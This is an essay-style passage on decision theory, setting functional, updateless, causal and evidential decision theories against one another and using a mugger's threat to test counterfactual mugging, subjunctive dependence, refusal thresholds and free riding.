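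The two sides disagree less about future muggings. Critics can accept that you should now become someone who will pay in any counterfactual mugging that a predictor has not yet set up. They object to paying in one that began before you had considered the matter. Defenders respond that no agent starts life in the middle of a decision problem. She learned to reason, or someone built her, and either process could have prepared her to pay. The objection is weaker for street robbery, because most people hear about muggers long before they meet one and have time to choose a policy.

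Neal's point about simulations in Newcomb's problem gives another reason to pay. The agent might be the predictor's simulation, in which case agreeing to pay will earn the real agent $10,000. If she cares about the real agent, paying is worthwhile as long as she has more than about a 1% chance of being the simulation. This argument gives the victim of an ordinary mugging little reason to pay, because an ordinary mugger can't simulate anyone in that much detail.

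On an intermediate view, you care about worlds that didn't happen, but less than you care about your own. If you give the heads world a weight of *k*, where 1 means full concern and 0 means none, you should pay the predictor when *k* × $10,000 is more than $100, that is, when *k* is above 1%. If the prize on heads were only $101, *k* would have to be above about 99%.

The same method works for the mugger in the alley. A refuser who faces his gun is the one in 10,000 whom he misjudged, and refusing costs her an average of $99,900 more than paying. In the other 9,999 cases, a policy of refusing saves $100 each time, or $999,900 in total. She should refuse only if she weights those cases at about 10% or more. Someone whose *k* is 5% should therefore pay both Nesov's predictor and the mugger. The figures are the same if *k* is your probability that worlds you have ruled out should count in full.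 If you are 95% sure that they shouldn't count at all, the chance that you are wrong is still enough reason to pay the predictor, but it is not enough to refuse the mugger.

### When the coin is a fact of mathematics

What an updateless agent should do is less clear if the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have paid you $10,000 if it were even and you were someone who would pay the $100. If the predictor uses the first digit, which is 3, refusing seems sensible, because you have known that digit since school and would never have agreed to bet that it was even.

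Now suppose the predictor uses a digit so far along that you can't work it out. You would give even odds on it and would gladly agree to the deal. But while a coin could land either way before the toss, the digit was always fixed, so agreeing "in advance" can only mean agreeing before you knew what it was. More time to think could then leave you worse off, because if you calculate the digit, find that it is odd and update on that, you will refuse to pay. A predictor who foresees this would not have given you $10,000 if the digit had been even.

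An agent can't avoid the problem by refusing to update on any mathematics, because she needs some mathematics to compare policies. An updateless theory therefore has to specify her starting beliefs. Even a UDT agent refuses to pay Nesov's predictor if those beliefs include that the coin landed tails.

A mugging victim's starting beliefs matter in the same way. If she judges refusal by what she believed before she left home, she can count in its favor every mugger who would leave a refuser alone. If she assumes that a mugger will pull a gun on her tonight whatever her policy is, she can't credit refusal with preventing that, and she should hand over her wallet.

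## Whether a mugger's expectation depends on your decision

Refusers might meet fewer muggers than payers do even if refusing doesn't deter muggers. Suppose one gene makes people both stubborn and broad-shouldered, and muggers avoid broad-shouldered people. Police records would then show that refusers seldom meet muggers. But deciding to refuse wouldn't broaden your shoulders, so muggers would approach you as often as before.

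An FDT agent therefore can't take *t_pay* and *t_refuse* directly from crime statistics. She needs to know how likely she herself would be to meet a mugger if her decision function returned "pay" and if it returned "refuse". These two probabilities differ only if the mugger's choice of victim depends on that function.

### How a prediction can depend on a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. They illustrate this by adding a scribe in Paris to their example of two calculators working out the same sum. She writes down what one calculator displays, so her note depends causally on the calculator and subjunctively on the sum.

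The calculators would agree even if one were made by humans and the other by aliens on the opposite side of the universe who had discovered arithmetic independently. The chance that a cosmic ray changes a digit weakens the link between their answers but doesn't remove it. Similarly, a mugger who pictures how you would react to a gun is working on the same problem as you, perhaps badly. But broad shoulders, like the calculators' pink cases, may go with a particular answer and still wouldn't change if the answer did.

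### Three muggers

A mugger might have a machine that simulates your thinking, and run it before he approaches to see what you would do at gunpoint. The simulation computes your decision function, so if that function returned "refuse", the simulation would too, and he would expect a refusal. His expectation therefore subjunctively depends on your decision, and an FDT agent may refuse him if he leaves refusers alone and his machine is accurate enough. In the earlier example of a $100 wallet and a mugger who shoots 1% of refusers, the machine would have to mistake fewer than one refuser in 1,000 for a payer.

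An agent who could tell whether she was in the simulation would do better still. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* describes such an agent in Newcomb's problem, who takes one box if she is simulated and both if she is real. With a mugger, she would refuse in the simulation, which keeps the real mugger away, and pay if he came by mistake.

Another mugger judges people by type, robbing tourists but not locals because he has heard that tourists pay. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a similar predictor in Newcomb's problem, who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like your decision function, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats the prediction as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this.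 If so, FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a reason for adopting the theory.

*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that an FDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor goes by nationality alone. A Scot who takes only one box overestimates the predictor, and a tourist who refuses the mugger makes the same mistake. She looks like a tourist whatever she decides, so refusing doesn't make him any less likely to approach. An FDT agent in her place would therefore pay.

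Another of MacAskill's examples, a predictor who knows how you have acted in the past, is less clear. If you once refused a mugger, and this mugger heard about it, his expectation comes from an earlier output of what may be the same decision function. When you imagine paying now, you may also have to imagine having paid then.

The last mugger knows only that most people pay, and he robs whoever comes along next. He approaches payers and refusers equally often, so his expectation isn't even correlated with the victim's choice. An FDT agent pays him too, unless so many of his earlier victims made decisions linked to hers that a different output from her decision procedure would have changed his belief that most people pay.

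| What the mugger goes by | If your function returned "refuse" | Relation to your decision | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of you | He would expect you to refuse | Subjunctive dependence | Refuses if he spares refusers and almost never errs |
| Your type | He would still expect you to pay | Correlation | Pays |
| The fact that most people pay | He would still expect you to pay | Usually none | Pays |

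Many real muggers probably also judge people by how they look and move. If your resolve shows in your face, your decision function does affect what the mugger sees. *Pragmatic FDT* considers a shrewd human predictor and concludes that the connection is real, but that gut instinct is usually too limited to make taking one box worthwhile in Newcomb's problem. For refusing a mugger to be worthwhile, the predictor must be even better.

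### Imagining that a calculation came out differently

Even the case of the mugger with the simulator is difficult, because a decision function always returns the same choice given the same beliefs, goals and observations, just as 6288 + 1048 always makes 7336. If an agent's function returns "pay", it cannot return "refuse" for the same input in any possible world. But she has to imagine that it does to work out how refusing would go. Philosophers call this counterpossible reasoning, which means asking what would be true if something impossible were true.

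Ideally, FDT's formula would contain an operation that makes a mathematical statement true and then recalculates everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't have a satisfactory way to define one, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a diagram showing which things depend on which calculations. For a mugging, someone has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the victim's decision function to the mugger's expectation, and the theory has no general method for deciding.

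They consider whether an agent could avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function. She could use a different one, but the mugger's machine simulates the function she actually uses. For the simulation to match her new choice, she would have to imagine the machine treating her actual function as if it gave the other function's answer, which brings the impossibility back.

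Schwarz raises three objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The first comes from proof by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, and accept whatever follows. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so a victim who reasoned this way could prove that if her function returned "refuse", the mugger would stay away, and also that he would come.

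Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would make sense. The agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that it rules out, and standard probability theory doesn't allow that. Finally, philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event went differently at a particular time, but they have no good model for supposing that a function gives a different answer wherever and whenever anyone computes it.

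MacAskill tries the exercise and reaches a similar conclusion. When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, its laws of nature are so different that there may be no atoms. Such a world would have no muggers or wallets, so imagining it can't help a victim decide whether to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, because people already reason about impossible things. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to know how this predictor's prediction would change, which is a narrower task than imagining a whole world with different arithmetic. This answer is reasonable for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do. It is weaker for one who already knows that she will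 pay, because she knows that the supposition that she refuses is false.

Abram Demski, who defends FDT in comments on MacAskill's critique, thinks logical induction answers part of Schwarz's worry about probability. This method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything her beliefs entail. So far, however, it has produced only a kind of evidential reasoning, in which the agent considers what her choice would be evidence of. Demski agrees that the problem would look fatal if some other theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can, because if physics is ultimately mathematics, a CDT agent who imagines a different act must also imagine different mathematics.

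Schwarz denies that CDT agents have this problem. When a CDT agent imagines taking one box, she can also imagine her decision function returning "one box", so she doesn't have to imagine her hand acting against its output. Even if CDT and FDT shared the problem, that wouldn't show how a mugger's expectation depends on an FDT victim's decision. Both sides can agree that handing over a wallet gives it to the mugger, but they don't agree on how a different decision would have affected his earlier guess.

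Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who refuses", which is possible because some agents do refuse. This may be the most natural way for a person to think about a mugging, but it doesn't specify what else she should imagine being different. To be someone who refuses, she might have needed a different upbringing, different friends or the gene for broad shoulders, and the mugger may be responding to any of these.

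### Which calculation a mugger is doing

MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which calculation a physical thing performs. He imagines a calculator from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then flips the sign of the answer. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it performs the same calculation as ours and writes the result differently. MacAskill argues that which calculation it performs depends on how people read the display, not on anything inside the machine.

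Whether you should pay a mugger who predicts you with a machine would depend on how the machine's output is interpreted. You should refuse if, on that interpretation, the machine computes your decision function, and pay if it computes something else. Allowing any consistent interpretation would link your decision to too many other things. MacAskill suggests that some process in the US economy might happen to match your decision function, and you would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever you imagined a different choice.

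*Pragmatic FDT* replies that the foreign calculator matches ours once you relabel its outputs, and that nobody needs to know what it is "really" computing. The match can also be partial, since two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike to a low offer and have nothing else in common. An agent avoids links with the economy by using only matches she can find, check and gain from. Nobody has found a useful match between a brain and the economy.

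This handles the calculators well. A mugger's simulation can signal refusal with a red light or a green one, as long as he knows which color means refusal. The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends on which matches she can find. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities may rightly choose differently in the same situation. For example, an engineer who understood the mugger's machine might refuse, while someone who couldn't tell it from a bluff would pay.

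Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, goes further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. According to the post, FDT gives no answer unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of you, because any less exact predictor computes a different function. To apply the theory, you would have to know what that function would return in an impossible world where yours returned something else, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle this.

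Bentham's Bulldog points out that defining dependence statistically, by how often the predictor's answer matches yours, turns FDT into a version of EDT that doesn't update on what it sees. A prediction based on a gene linked to taking two boxes would then count as depending on your choice, and so would a mugger's expectation based on looking at your shoulders. Defenders of FDT need a measure of similarity between calculations that isn't just a correlation between their results, and Bentham's Bulldog argues that no such measure exists.

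Some defenders answer that exact copying isn't necessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post imagines two programs deciding whether to cooperate with each other. One is in a red room and the other in a blue room, and their programming languages are the same except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. One program can prove that translating between the languages never changes what a program does, and that swapping the colours doesn't affect the reasoning. It can then conclude, without relying on any record of how often the two have agreed, that if it cooperates, so will the other.

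This example refutes the claim that only an exact copy will do, but it doesn't settle the case of a human mugger. Nobody can write out the mugger's reasoning as a program and prove that it gives the same answer as the victim's. His hunch might depend partly on her reasoning and partly on her clothes. The defenders haven't agreed on how to determine how much of the hunch would change with her decision.

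Bentham's Bulldog also describes a predictor whose simulation of you is 99.9% accurate and errs in exactly the cases where a gene test would err. The simulation and the test always agree, so it shouldn't matter which one the predictor uses, but FDT supposedly recommends taking one box if it uses the simulation and both if it uses the gene test. Commenters on LessWrong reply that an FDT agent takes both boxes either way. If the simulation always agrees with the gene test, its answer doesn't depend on what the agent decides, however elaborate the simulation is. This reply is convincing, and it clarifies the test for muggers. Even if a mugger built a detailed model of your mind, refusing wouldn't deter him if the model always gave the answer he would get from a glance at your shoulders.

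The same point helps answer MacAskill's objection that FDT is too sensitive to tiny differences. He imagines a series of cases where a simple physical cause, such as a lesion, gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski answers that any theory that compares expected values has sharp switching points. An agent can also weight a possible link by how likely it is to be real, as *Pragmatic FDT* recommends, instead of treating a doubtful predictor as either a full predictor or none. A small change in the predictor then makes only a small change in the value of refusing.

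In most street muggings, these disputes don't change what an FDT agent does. Suppose the mugger never approaches refusers if the link is real, and approaches them as often as payers if it isn't. With the figures above, you would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the link to refuse. A link that is open to dispute is less certain than that, so you should pay. The disputes matter more when the demand is larger. If the mugger wanted $10,000, you would only have to be more than 90% sure to refuse, and careful people might disagree about whether to be that sure.

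### Who counts as similar to you

A mugger may base his expectation on other victims' behaviour. Your decision can then affect his expectation only through victims whose decisions are linked to yours, so it matters who the other victims are.

Your decision is linked only to the decisions of people who make the same calculation as you. Some people refuse out of pride, because they are drunk, or because they think the gun is a toy. They would still refuse if your reasoning favoured paying, so their agreement with you is a coincidence. Likewise, someone who hands over her wallet in a panic has made no calculation that yours could match.

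People who have read about FDT aren't the right group either. Many of them reject the theory, and some who accept it would forget it when threatened with a gun. People who have never heard of it might weigh the same considerations and reach the same answer on their own.

On Schwarz's reading of FDT, an agent who considers a different choice supposes that the theory itself recommends it, so she must imagine everyone who follows FDT making that choice in the same situation. He gives the example of someone who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. Schwarz argues that because this person values existing even in misery, FDT recommends that he have children. A follower of FDT can therefore do worse than a CDT agent because of a link to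 someone else's past decision.

The people whose choices are most likely to be linked to yours are those who reason as you do about the same question. One test is whether a person would have chosen differently if your reasoning had come out differently. Someone who compares the value of her wallet with the risk of being shot, and asks whether muggers can recognise refusers, may well be linked to you in this way. But her inputs must also be similar. If her mugger wants $10,000 and yours wants $100, the same function can output "refuse" for her and "pay" for you. Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed, and FDT has no settled answer. So it is unclear whether imagining that you refuse to hand over $100 means imagining that a similar person refuses to hand over $90.

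Links can also vary in strength. Demski returns to MacAskill's Scots and supposes that a tenth of them read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influences how they choose. If you are one of that tenth, imagining a different choice for yourself may mean imagining a different choice for all of them. A predictor who goes by nationality would then have seen slightly different behaviour from Scots in general. Demski says the difference may be too small to change the prediction.

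A mugger who knows only that most people pay will usually expect you to pay, whatever you decide. Suppose he has robbed 1,000 people and 950 of them paid, including 20 who reasoned as you do. If your shared reasoning had favoured refusal, 930 would have paid, so he would still expect the next person to pay and would still rob you. Refusing could deter him only if people who reason as you do made up a much larger share of his victims. That is unlikely if most people at gunpoint hand over their wallets without reasoning about it.

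## Refusal as a policy among many potential victims

If most people reasoned about muggers as you do, your policy could help determine whether mugging is profitable. One thought experiment compares two scenarios with a thousand people and one mugger. In scenario A, the mugger threatens one person, then another the next day, and both hand over their wallets. Other people notice that mugging is lucrative and take it up, until everyone has lost a wallet. In scenario B, the first victim refuses, and the mugger shoots her and flees with nothing. The same thing happens the next day and the day after, until he gives up because he isn't making any money.

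Neither scenario is realistic, but B is better only if it prevents a very large number of thefts for each death, even though it might seem preferable because most people keep both their wallets and their lives. Suppose again that a wallet is worth $100 and that getting shot is as bad as losing $10 million. If everyone in the town pays once, they lose $100,000 in total. One death is as bad as the loss of 100,000 wallets, so B has to prevent more than 100,000 thefts for each person who dies. A mugger who robs one person a day would need about 274 years to steal that many wallets.

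The spread of mugging in scenario A strengthens the case for refusing. If paying would attract 100 muggers who each rob one person a day, a single death that kept them all away would prevent enough thefts to offset the loss in 1,000 days. But each resident of such a town would lose a wallet every ten days, which is an extraordinary amount of crime. The case for refusing is also stronger if the mugger doesn't shoot everyone who refuses. If he shoots 1% of refusers and gives up after ten refusals, the average cost is $1 million, or 10,000 wallets, which one mugger would still need 27 years to steal.

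### Muggers who foresee refusal and muggers who learn

The mugger in scenario B doesn't know that people will refuse. He finds out by threatening them, so some of them have to die before he stops. A mugger who could foresee their refusals, like the blackmailer who predicts her victim's answer, would never threaten anyone, and ideally nobody would die.

When a mugger learns from failed attempts, each refusal changes what he expects from the next victim. This effect is causal, so a CDT agent can take it into account. If she cared enough about her neighbours, she would refuse whenever her own refusal would prevent enough thefts. But one failed robbery will seldom make a mugger retire. When an FDT agent whose decision is linked to her neighbours' decisions imagines refusing, she imagines all of them refusing too, so she can consider the combined effect of the refusals that make him quit.

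If the first victim cares only about herself, having neighbours whose decisions are linked to hers doesn't help her, because the mugger had learned nothing before he met her and their refusals come too late to save her. The 900th person on his list benefits a great deal, because the mugger gives up before he reaches her. If nobody knows the order in advance and one person in a thousand will die, each resident accepts an average loss of $10,000 under the policy. A selfish resident judging the policy beforehand would favour it only if she otherwise expected to lose more than 100 wallets. Whether the person who turns out to be first should still refuse is a separate dispute.

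Foresight and learning can also work together. A mugger who has heard that people in this town refuse may expect a refusal from someone he has never seen. He can predict her response only because earlier victims took the risk of refusing.

### How many people have to refuse

Suppose a mugger can't tell payers from refusers. Let *q* be the share of potential victims who refuse, and let *c* be what each attempt costs him in time, effort and risk of arrest. If the wallet is worth as much to him as to its owner, his average profit from an attempt is

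(1 − *q*) × *w* − *c*

Mugging loses money on average once the fraction of people who refuse, *q*, is greater than 1 − *c*/*w*, where *c* is the mugger's cost per attempt and *w* is the amount in the wallet. If the wallet holds $100 and each attempt costs him $20, he loses money on average when more than 80% of people refuse.

Until the town passes that threshold, refusers risk being shot without deterring the mugger. The table shows the outcomes in a town of a thousand people if the mugger knows how many would refuse, approaches everyone once when doing so is profitable, and shoots 1% of refusers.

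| Refusers in the town | Mugger's average profit per attempt | Town's average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $100,000 |
| 500 | $30 | $50,050,000 |
| 790 | $1 | $79,021,000 |
| 810 | −$1 | Nothing, because he stays away |

If a campaign persuaded half the town to refuse, the town would lose about 500 times as much as if the campaign persuaded nobody. With 790 refusers the town would lose even more, but another 20 refusers would reduce the loss to zero.

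The top of this range is less safe if the mugger has to discover *q* for himself. If 85% of people refuse, he loses an average of $5 per attempt, but he gets a wallet from about one victim in seven and could easily blame his losses on bad luck. He would need roughly 200 attempts to distinguish this town from one where he breaks even. In that time, about 170 people would refuse him, and he would shoot one or two of them. If everyone refused, he would lose $20 every time and would notice much sooner.

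Real muggers also have different costs. A mugger whose attempts cost him $50 each gives up when half of his victims refuse, while one whose attempts cost $5 carries on until 95% do. In a city with many muggers, refusal would therefore drive them out gradually as it spread, and could prevent some muggings well before it reached 80%.

Fewer people have to refuse if carrying out the threat is costly for the mugger too. Shooting someone may bring a long prison sentence, for example. Let *k* be that cost to him. His average profit becomes

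(1 − *q*) × *w* − *c* − *q* × *s* × *k*

and mugging stops paying once *q* is greater than

(*w* − *c*) / (*w* + *s* × *k*)

If *k* is $1 million and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls quickly as he shoots more often.

| Share of refusers he shoots | Average cost to him of shooting, per refusal | Mugging stops paying when refusers exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | 80% |
| 0.01% | $100 | 40% |
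| 0.1% | $1,000 | About 7% |
| 1% | $10,000 | About 0.8% |

In the bottom row, the mugger makes $80 from each payer and loses about $10,000 on each refuser, so he needs more than 125 payers for every refuser to profit. If he mugs a town of a thousand people, eight refusers are enough to make him lose money overall.

That makes refusal look much more promising. But surely more than 0.8% of people would refuse a mugger because they were proud, panicked or drunk. If so, muggers with these costs should already have given up. Those who remain probably shoot less often than assumed here, expect to get away with it, or don't calculate their profits. A mugger who did would also rather run away than shoot. If he always ran, refusing would be safe, but the threshold would return to 80%.

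### Free riders

The first victim in the thought experiment would most prefer a third scenario, in which she pays and everyone else refuses. She would lose $100, and her neighbours would get rid of the mugger. Everyone else would also prefer to be in her position, and if they all act on that preference, the result is scenario A.

A CDT agent facing a mugger who shoots 1% of refusers loses $100 if she pays and $100,000 on average if she refuses. Her single decision is very unlikely to move the town past the threshold, so she pays and hopes that others refuse.

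An FDT agent can't free ride on people linked to her, because when she imagines paying, she imagines them paying too. But she can free ride on everyone else. Suppose the threshold is 80% and her linked group makes up 10% of the town.

| Others who refuse whatever her group does | Total if her group refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | Pays, because refusing deters nobody |
| 75% | 85% | May refuse, because her group makes the difference |
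| 85% | 95% | Pays, because the others already deter muggers |

In the middle row, she still refuses only if passing the threshold prevents nearly all muggings. With these figures, the rule for a single victim requires it to prevent all but one in a thousand, because a mugger who hasn't heard about the town may still turn up. The 15% of residents who would pay get the same protection as she does, at much less risk.

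In the bottom row, an FDT agent sees no reason to join her neighbours in refusing. They would refuse whether she did or not, so joining them would put her in danger for nothing. FDT removes the free-rider problem within a group whose decisions are linked, but not between that group and the rest of the town.

Linked agents might not all need to refuse. If everyone in the town were linked and the threshold were 80%, they could follow a policy such as "refuse if you were born before late October, otherwise pay". About 81% would refuse, and the rest would be safer if an ignorant mugger appeared. Agents have to choose a whole policy to reach this solution, because people with different birthdays must act differently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that choosing policies instead of single acts matters only in some dilemmas with several agents, and a town of potential victims could be one of them.

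### When muggers can recognise refusers

If muggers can recognise refusers, refusal works without a threshold number of people adopting it. A single refuser is safe even if all her neighbours pay, but her refusal doesn't protect them, because muggers can recognise payers too.

Her neighbours may even be worse off. Suppose a mugger robs one person a day and skips anyone who looks like a refuser. If half the town visibly refuses, he robs each payer twice as often as before, and if 90% do, ten times as often. Refusing only moves the muggings onto other people, and the town loses just as much money, until payers become so hard to find that he gives up.

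Payers would then have a good reason to pass themselves off as refusers, so a sign of refusal is worth having only if it is hard to fake as well as easy to read. A badge reading "I never pay" might protect the first people to wear one. Once payers bought badges too, muggers would learn to test some of the wearers by threatening them. Even if muggers threatened each badge wearer only a hundredth as often as each person without a badge, a genuine refuser would lose ten times as much on average as an honest payer.

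### Ten people in a voting booth

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a linked group succeeds without sacrificing anyone. Ten people can each spend $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten independently choose to vote. If they all know that everyone in the group follows CDT, nobody votes unless she is convinced that the other nine will. FDT agents know that their decisions depend on one another's reasoning, so they all vote. Each spends $1,000 because she expects to receive $1,000,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she isn't acting out of altruism.

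The prize is so large that voting is worthwhile for her if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine all vote. If they vote independently, it is enough for each to have a 47% chance of voting.

Like the vote, a policy of refusing muggers can't work through one person alone, but its terms are much worse for the people who take part. When the vote succeeds, everyone who paid to vote receives the prize, whereas the victims whose refusals teach a mugger to give up die before anyone benefits. Refusal also allows free riding. All ten votes are needed to win the million, but in a town where 80% of residents must refuse, up to a fifth can pay muggers and still be protected by the rest. Refusers also risk more if they misjudge what others will do, since they may be killed, while a voter would lose $1,000.

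If muggers can foresee what the town will do, refusing is more like voting, in that everyone who adopts the policy shares in the safety. People are in danger only if a mugger makes a mistake. The remaining difficulty is the size of the group. Ten people who know one another's reasoning might be justified in treating their decisions as linked, but in a town, hundreds of people would have to do so.

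Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to one person over time. In their example, someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping today's gym session at $1,000. An FDT agent sees that next week's decision will resemble this week's, so she goes to the gym. She can't use this argument to justify letting a mugger kill her, because she wouldn't live to make the later decisions it relies on.

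### FDT agents in an evolving population

Groups can also come to refuse because refusers do better and become more common. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* tests FDT in this way, by making it compete directly with other theories, and also reports that FDT does well on classical problems in game theory.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how FDT agents could outcompete CDT agents. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two players each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays $1,000 more, so CDT agents defect. Two FDT agents who know that they reason alike both cooperate.

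An FDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would, if the other player's choice doesn't depend on her decision function. In a mixed population, FDT agents who could recognise one another would therefore earn $1,000,000 from each game they played together and $1,000 from each game against a CDT agent, while CDT agents would never earn more than $1,000 from a game.

FDT agents benefit in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can recognise one another, but that game doesn't involve a threat, so their success there doesn't directly show that they would do well in muggings. In a mugging, the mugger has to recognise them, and if he shoots 1% of refusers, he must identify FDT agents almost without error. Otherwise payers would do better on average and become more common.

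If muggers can't recognise refusers at all, natural selection favours paying, even in a town where refusal deters most muggers. Suppose 85% of people refuse, which makes mugging unprofitable. Occasionally a mugger who doesn't know this threatens people at random. Each payer he meets loses $100, and each refuser loses an average of $100,000. Payers therefore leave slightly more descendants, and the share of refusers gradually falls. Once it drops below 80%, mugging becomes profitable again, muggers return, and refusers die out faster. The population would be better off if everyone refused, but payers do better than refusers at every stage.

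### When to start counting

In an evolutionary simulation of muggings, a type would spread according to its average results, which for refusers include those whom muggers never approach as well as those whom they shoot. FDT evaluates policies in much the same way, so refusers' success in such a simulation is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a victim should consider only what can still happen to her.

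In *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, one commenter complains that the study compares FDT only with CDT, which the commenter considers obviously inferior, and not with EDT. The complaint is reasonable for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an EDT agent also cooperates with someone who reasons as she does, so doing better than CDT agents there wouldn't show that FDT is better than EDT. It would be weaker for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where an EDT agent who sees the million takes the extra $1,000 and an FDT agent leaves it. EDT and FDT agents could also behave differently in a simulated mugging, since an EDT agent pays at gunpoint.

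In another problem, a transparent box holds either $1 or $100. A predictor filled it after guessing whether you would take the $1 if you saw it. If she expected you to take it, she put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If she expected you to leave it, the probabilities were reversed. An EDT agent takes whatever is in the box and averages $1.99, while an FDT agent takes $100 but leaves $1, and averages $99.

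The critic of FDT replies that these averages start too early. Once the agent sees $1 in the box, taking it gains $1 and leaving it gains nothing. A defender answers that this is like comparing two bets on a die, one that wins on any number from 1 to 5 and one that wins only on 6, by looking only at the rolls that come up 6. This analogy is awkward for the defender in the mugging case, because a refuser at gunpoint already knows she is in the situation where her policy does badly, like someone who bet on 1 to 5 and has seen the die come up 6.

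The critic also objects to starting the count before the agent knows the rules of the game. At that stage she could face many situations, including some that punish FDT agents, so averaging over only the one that suits her is unfair. The defender replies that an FDT agent leaves the $1 only when the rules make leaving it worthwhile, rather than following a blanket rule against taking it. Likewise, an FDT agent in a town of payers has no reason to refuse just because refusal would work in a town of refusers.

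Philosophers have made similar objections to the claim that FDT achieves more utility. MacAskill agrees with the spirit of judging theories by the utility they achieve, but calls the criterion "importantly underspecified" and thinks FDT does badly on any precise version of it. Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole lifetime. If someone in the agent's world gave FDT agents worse options than CDT agents, the engineer shouldn't build an FDT agent.

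Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. One difficulty is that a game could punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent would always lose, even though the outcome depends only on behaviour.

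Even if evolution or an engineer favours agents who refuse, those agents needn't follow FDT. Schwarz suggests building a CDT agent with different desires. If she is so proud that she would rather see herself and the blackmailer both ruined than give in, refusing is the rational choice under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. He thinks a CDT agent who cares about others would be a better design for a world like ours.

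Pride can solve the free-rider problem too, because a proud person doesn't want to pay even when others would protect her. But if a mugger shoots 1% of refusers, she must value keeping her dignity at more than $99,900 to refuse him over a $100 wallet, or at more than $900 if he shoots one in 10,000. If her pride is strong enough to make her refuse in a town of refusers, she would also refuse in a town where everyone else pays, whereas an FDT agent would pay there.

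## Whether a victim at gunpoint should die for the policy

Refusing muggers might be the better policy on average, but you could still face a mugger who has misjudged you. If you are sure that he shoots everyone who refuses, keeping to the policy means dying over a wallet, while the policy's benefits go to people he left alone.

### Life or wallet

The person who proposed the thousand-person case thought a rational agent might prefer scenario B, in which victims refuse and die until the mugger gives up, to scenario A, in which everyone pays. A critic replied that a victim facing the mugger has a choice of "life or wallet", not a choice between A and B. She can pay and live or refuse and die, and a low chance of meeting a mugger doesn't help her because she has already met one.

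According to the critic, her death could be worthwhile only to the town as a whole, as if the town were one large agent giving up a small part of itself. TDT wouldn't change her choice. If her decision is linked to her neighbours', refusing may save more wallets, but the theory doesn't require her to value any number of strangers' wallets above her own life.

The proposer agreed about TDT but denied that scenario B depends on altruism. Someone might prefer a small chance of dying and a large chance of keeping her wallet to a large chance of losing it, which is reasonable if the chance of dying is small enough. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, a selfish person should accept a risk of up to 1 in 100,000 to save $100. People accept a small risk of death for a minor gain whenever they drive across town to a cheaper shop.

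The proposer is right that a policy of refusing is a gamble worth taking for a resident who doesn't yet know whom the mugger will threaten. The critic is right about what the victim can still gain once he has threatened her. They disagree about whether the earlier gamble gives her any reason to refuse after she has lost it. An enforceable promise could give her a reason, but FDT and UDT agents are supposed not to need promises.

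The critic also suspected that people's admiration for those who stand up to muggers affected their judgement. Real resisters mostly act on impulse or out of bravado and have a fair chance of surviving. Even religious martyrs expect a reward in heaven. To remove these associations, the critic imagined an all-powerful being that likes wallets and owns a killing booth. You can hand over your wallet or enter the booth, with the same effects on everyone else as in the mugging. The critic expected people to find paying less controversial in this version.

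### Reasons to accept being shot

A victim might let a mugger shoot her because she cares about the people he would rob next. With the figures above, if she cares about strangers' losses as much as her own, she should accept death only to prevent more than 100,000 thefts. If she cares a tenth as much, the threshold rises to a million. She has a much better reason if lives are at stake. For example, a parent might let a gunman kill her to stop him from finding her children.

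A CDT agent with the same values would also die for her children. The critic doubted that clear-thinking people would die for more abstract causes, and wondered whether a perfectly rational patriot would still value Estonia above his own life once he saw that his upbringing had produced the feeling. The proposer was less sure that willingness to die for a group is foreign to human values. Decision theory can't settle this, because it takes an agent's values as given.

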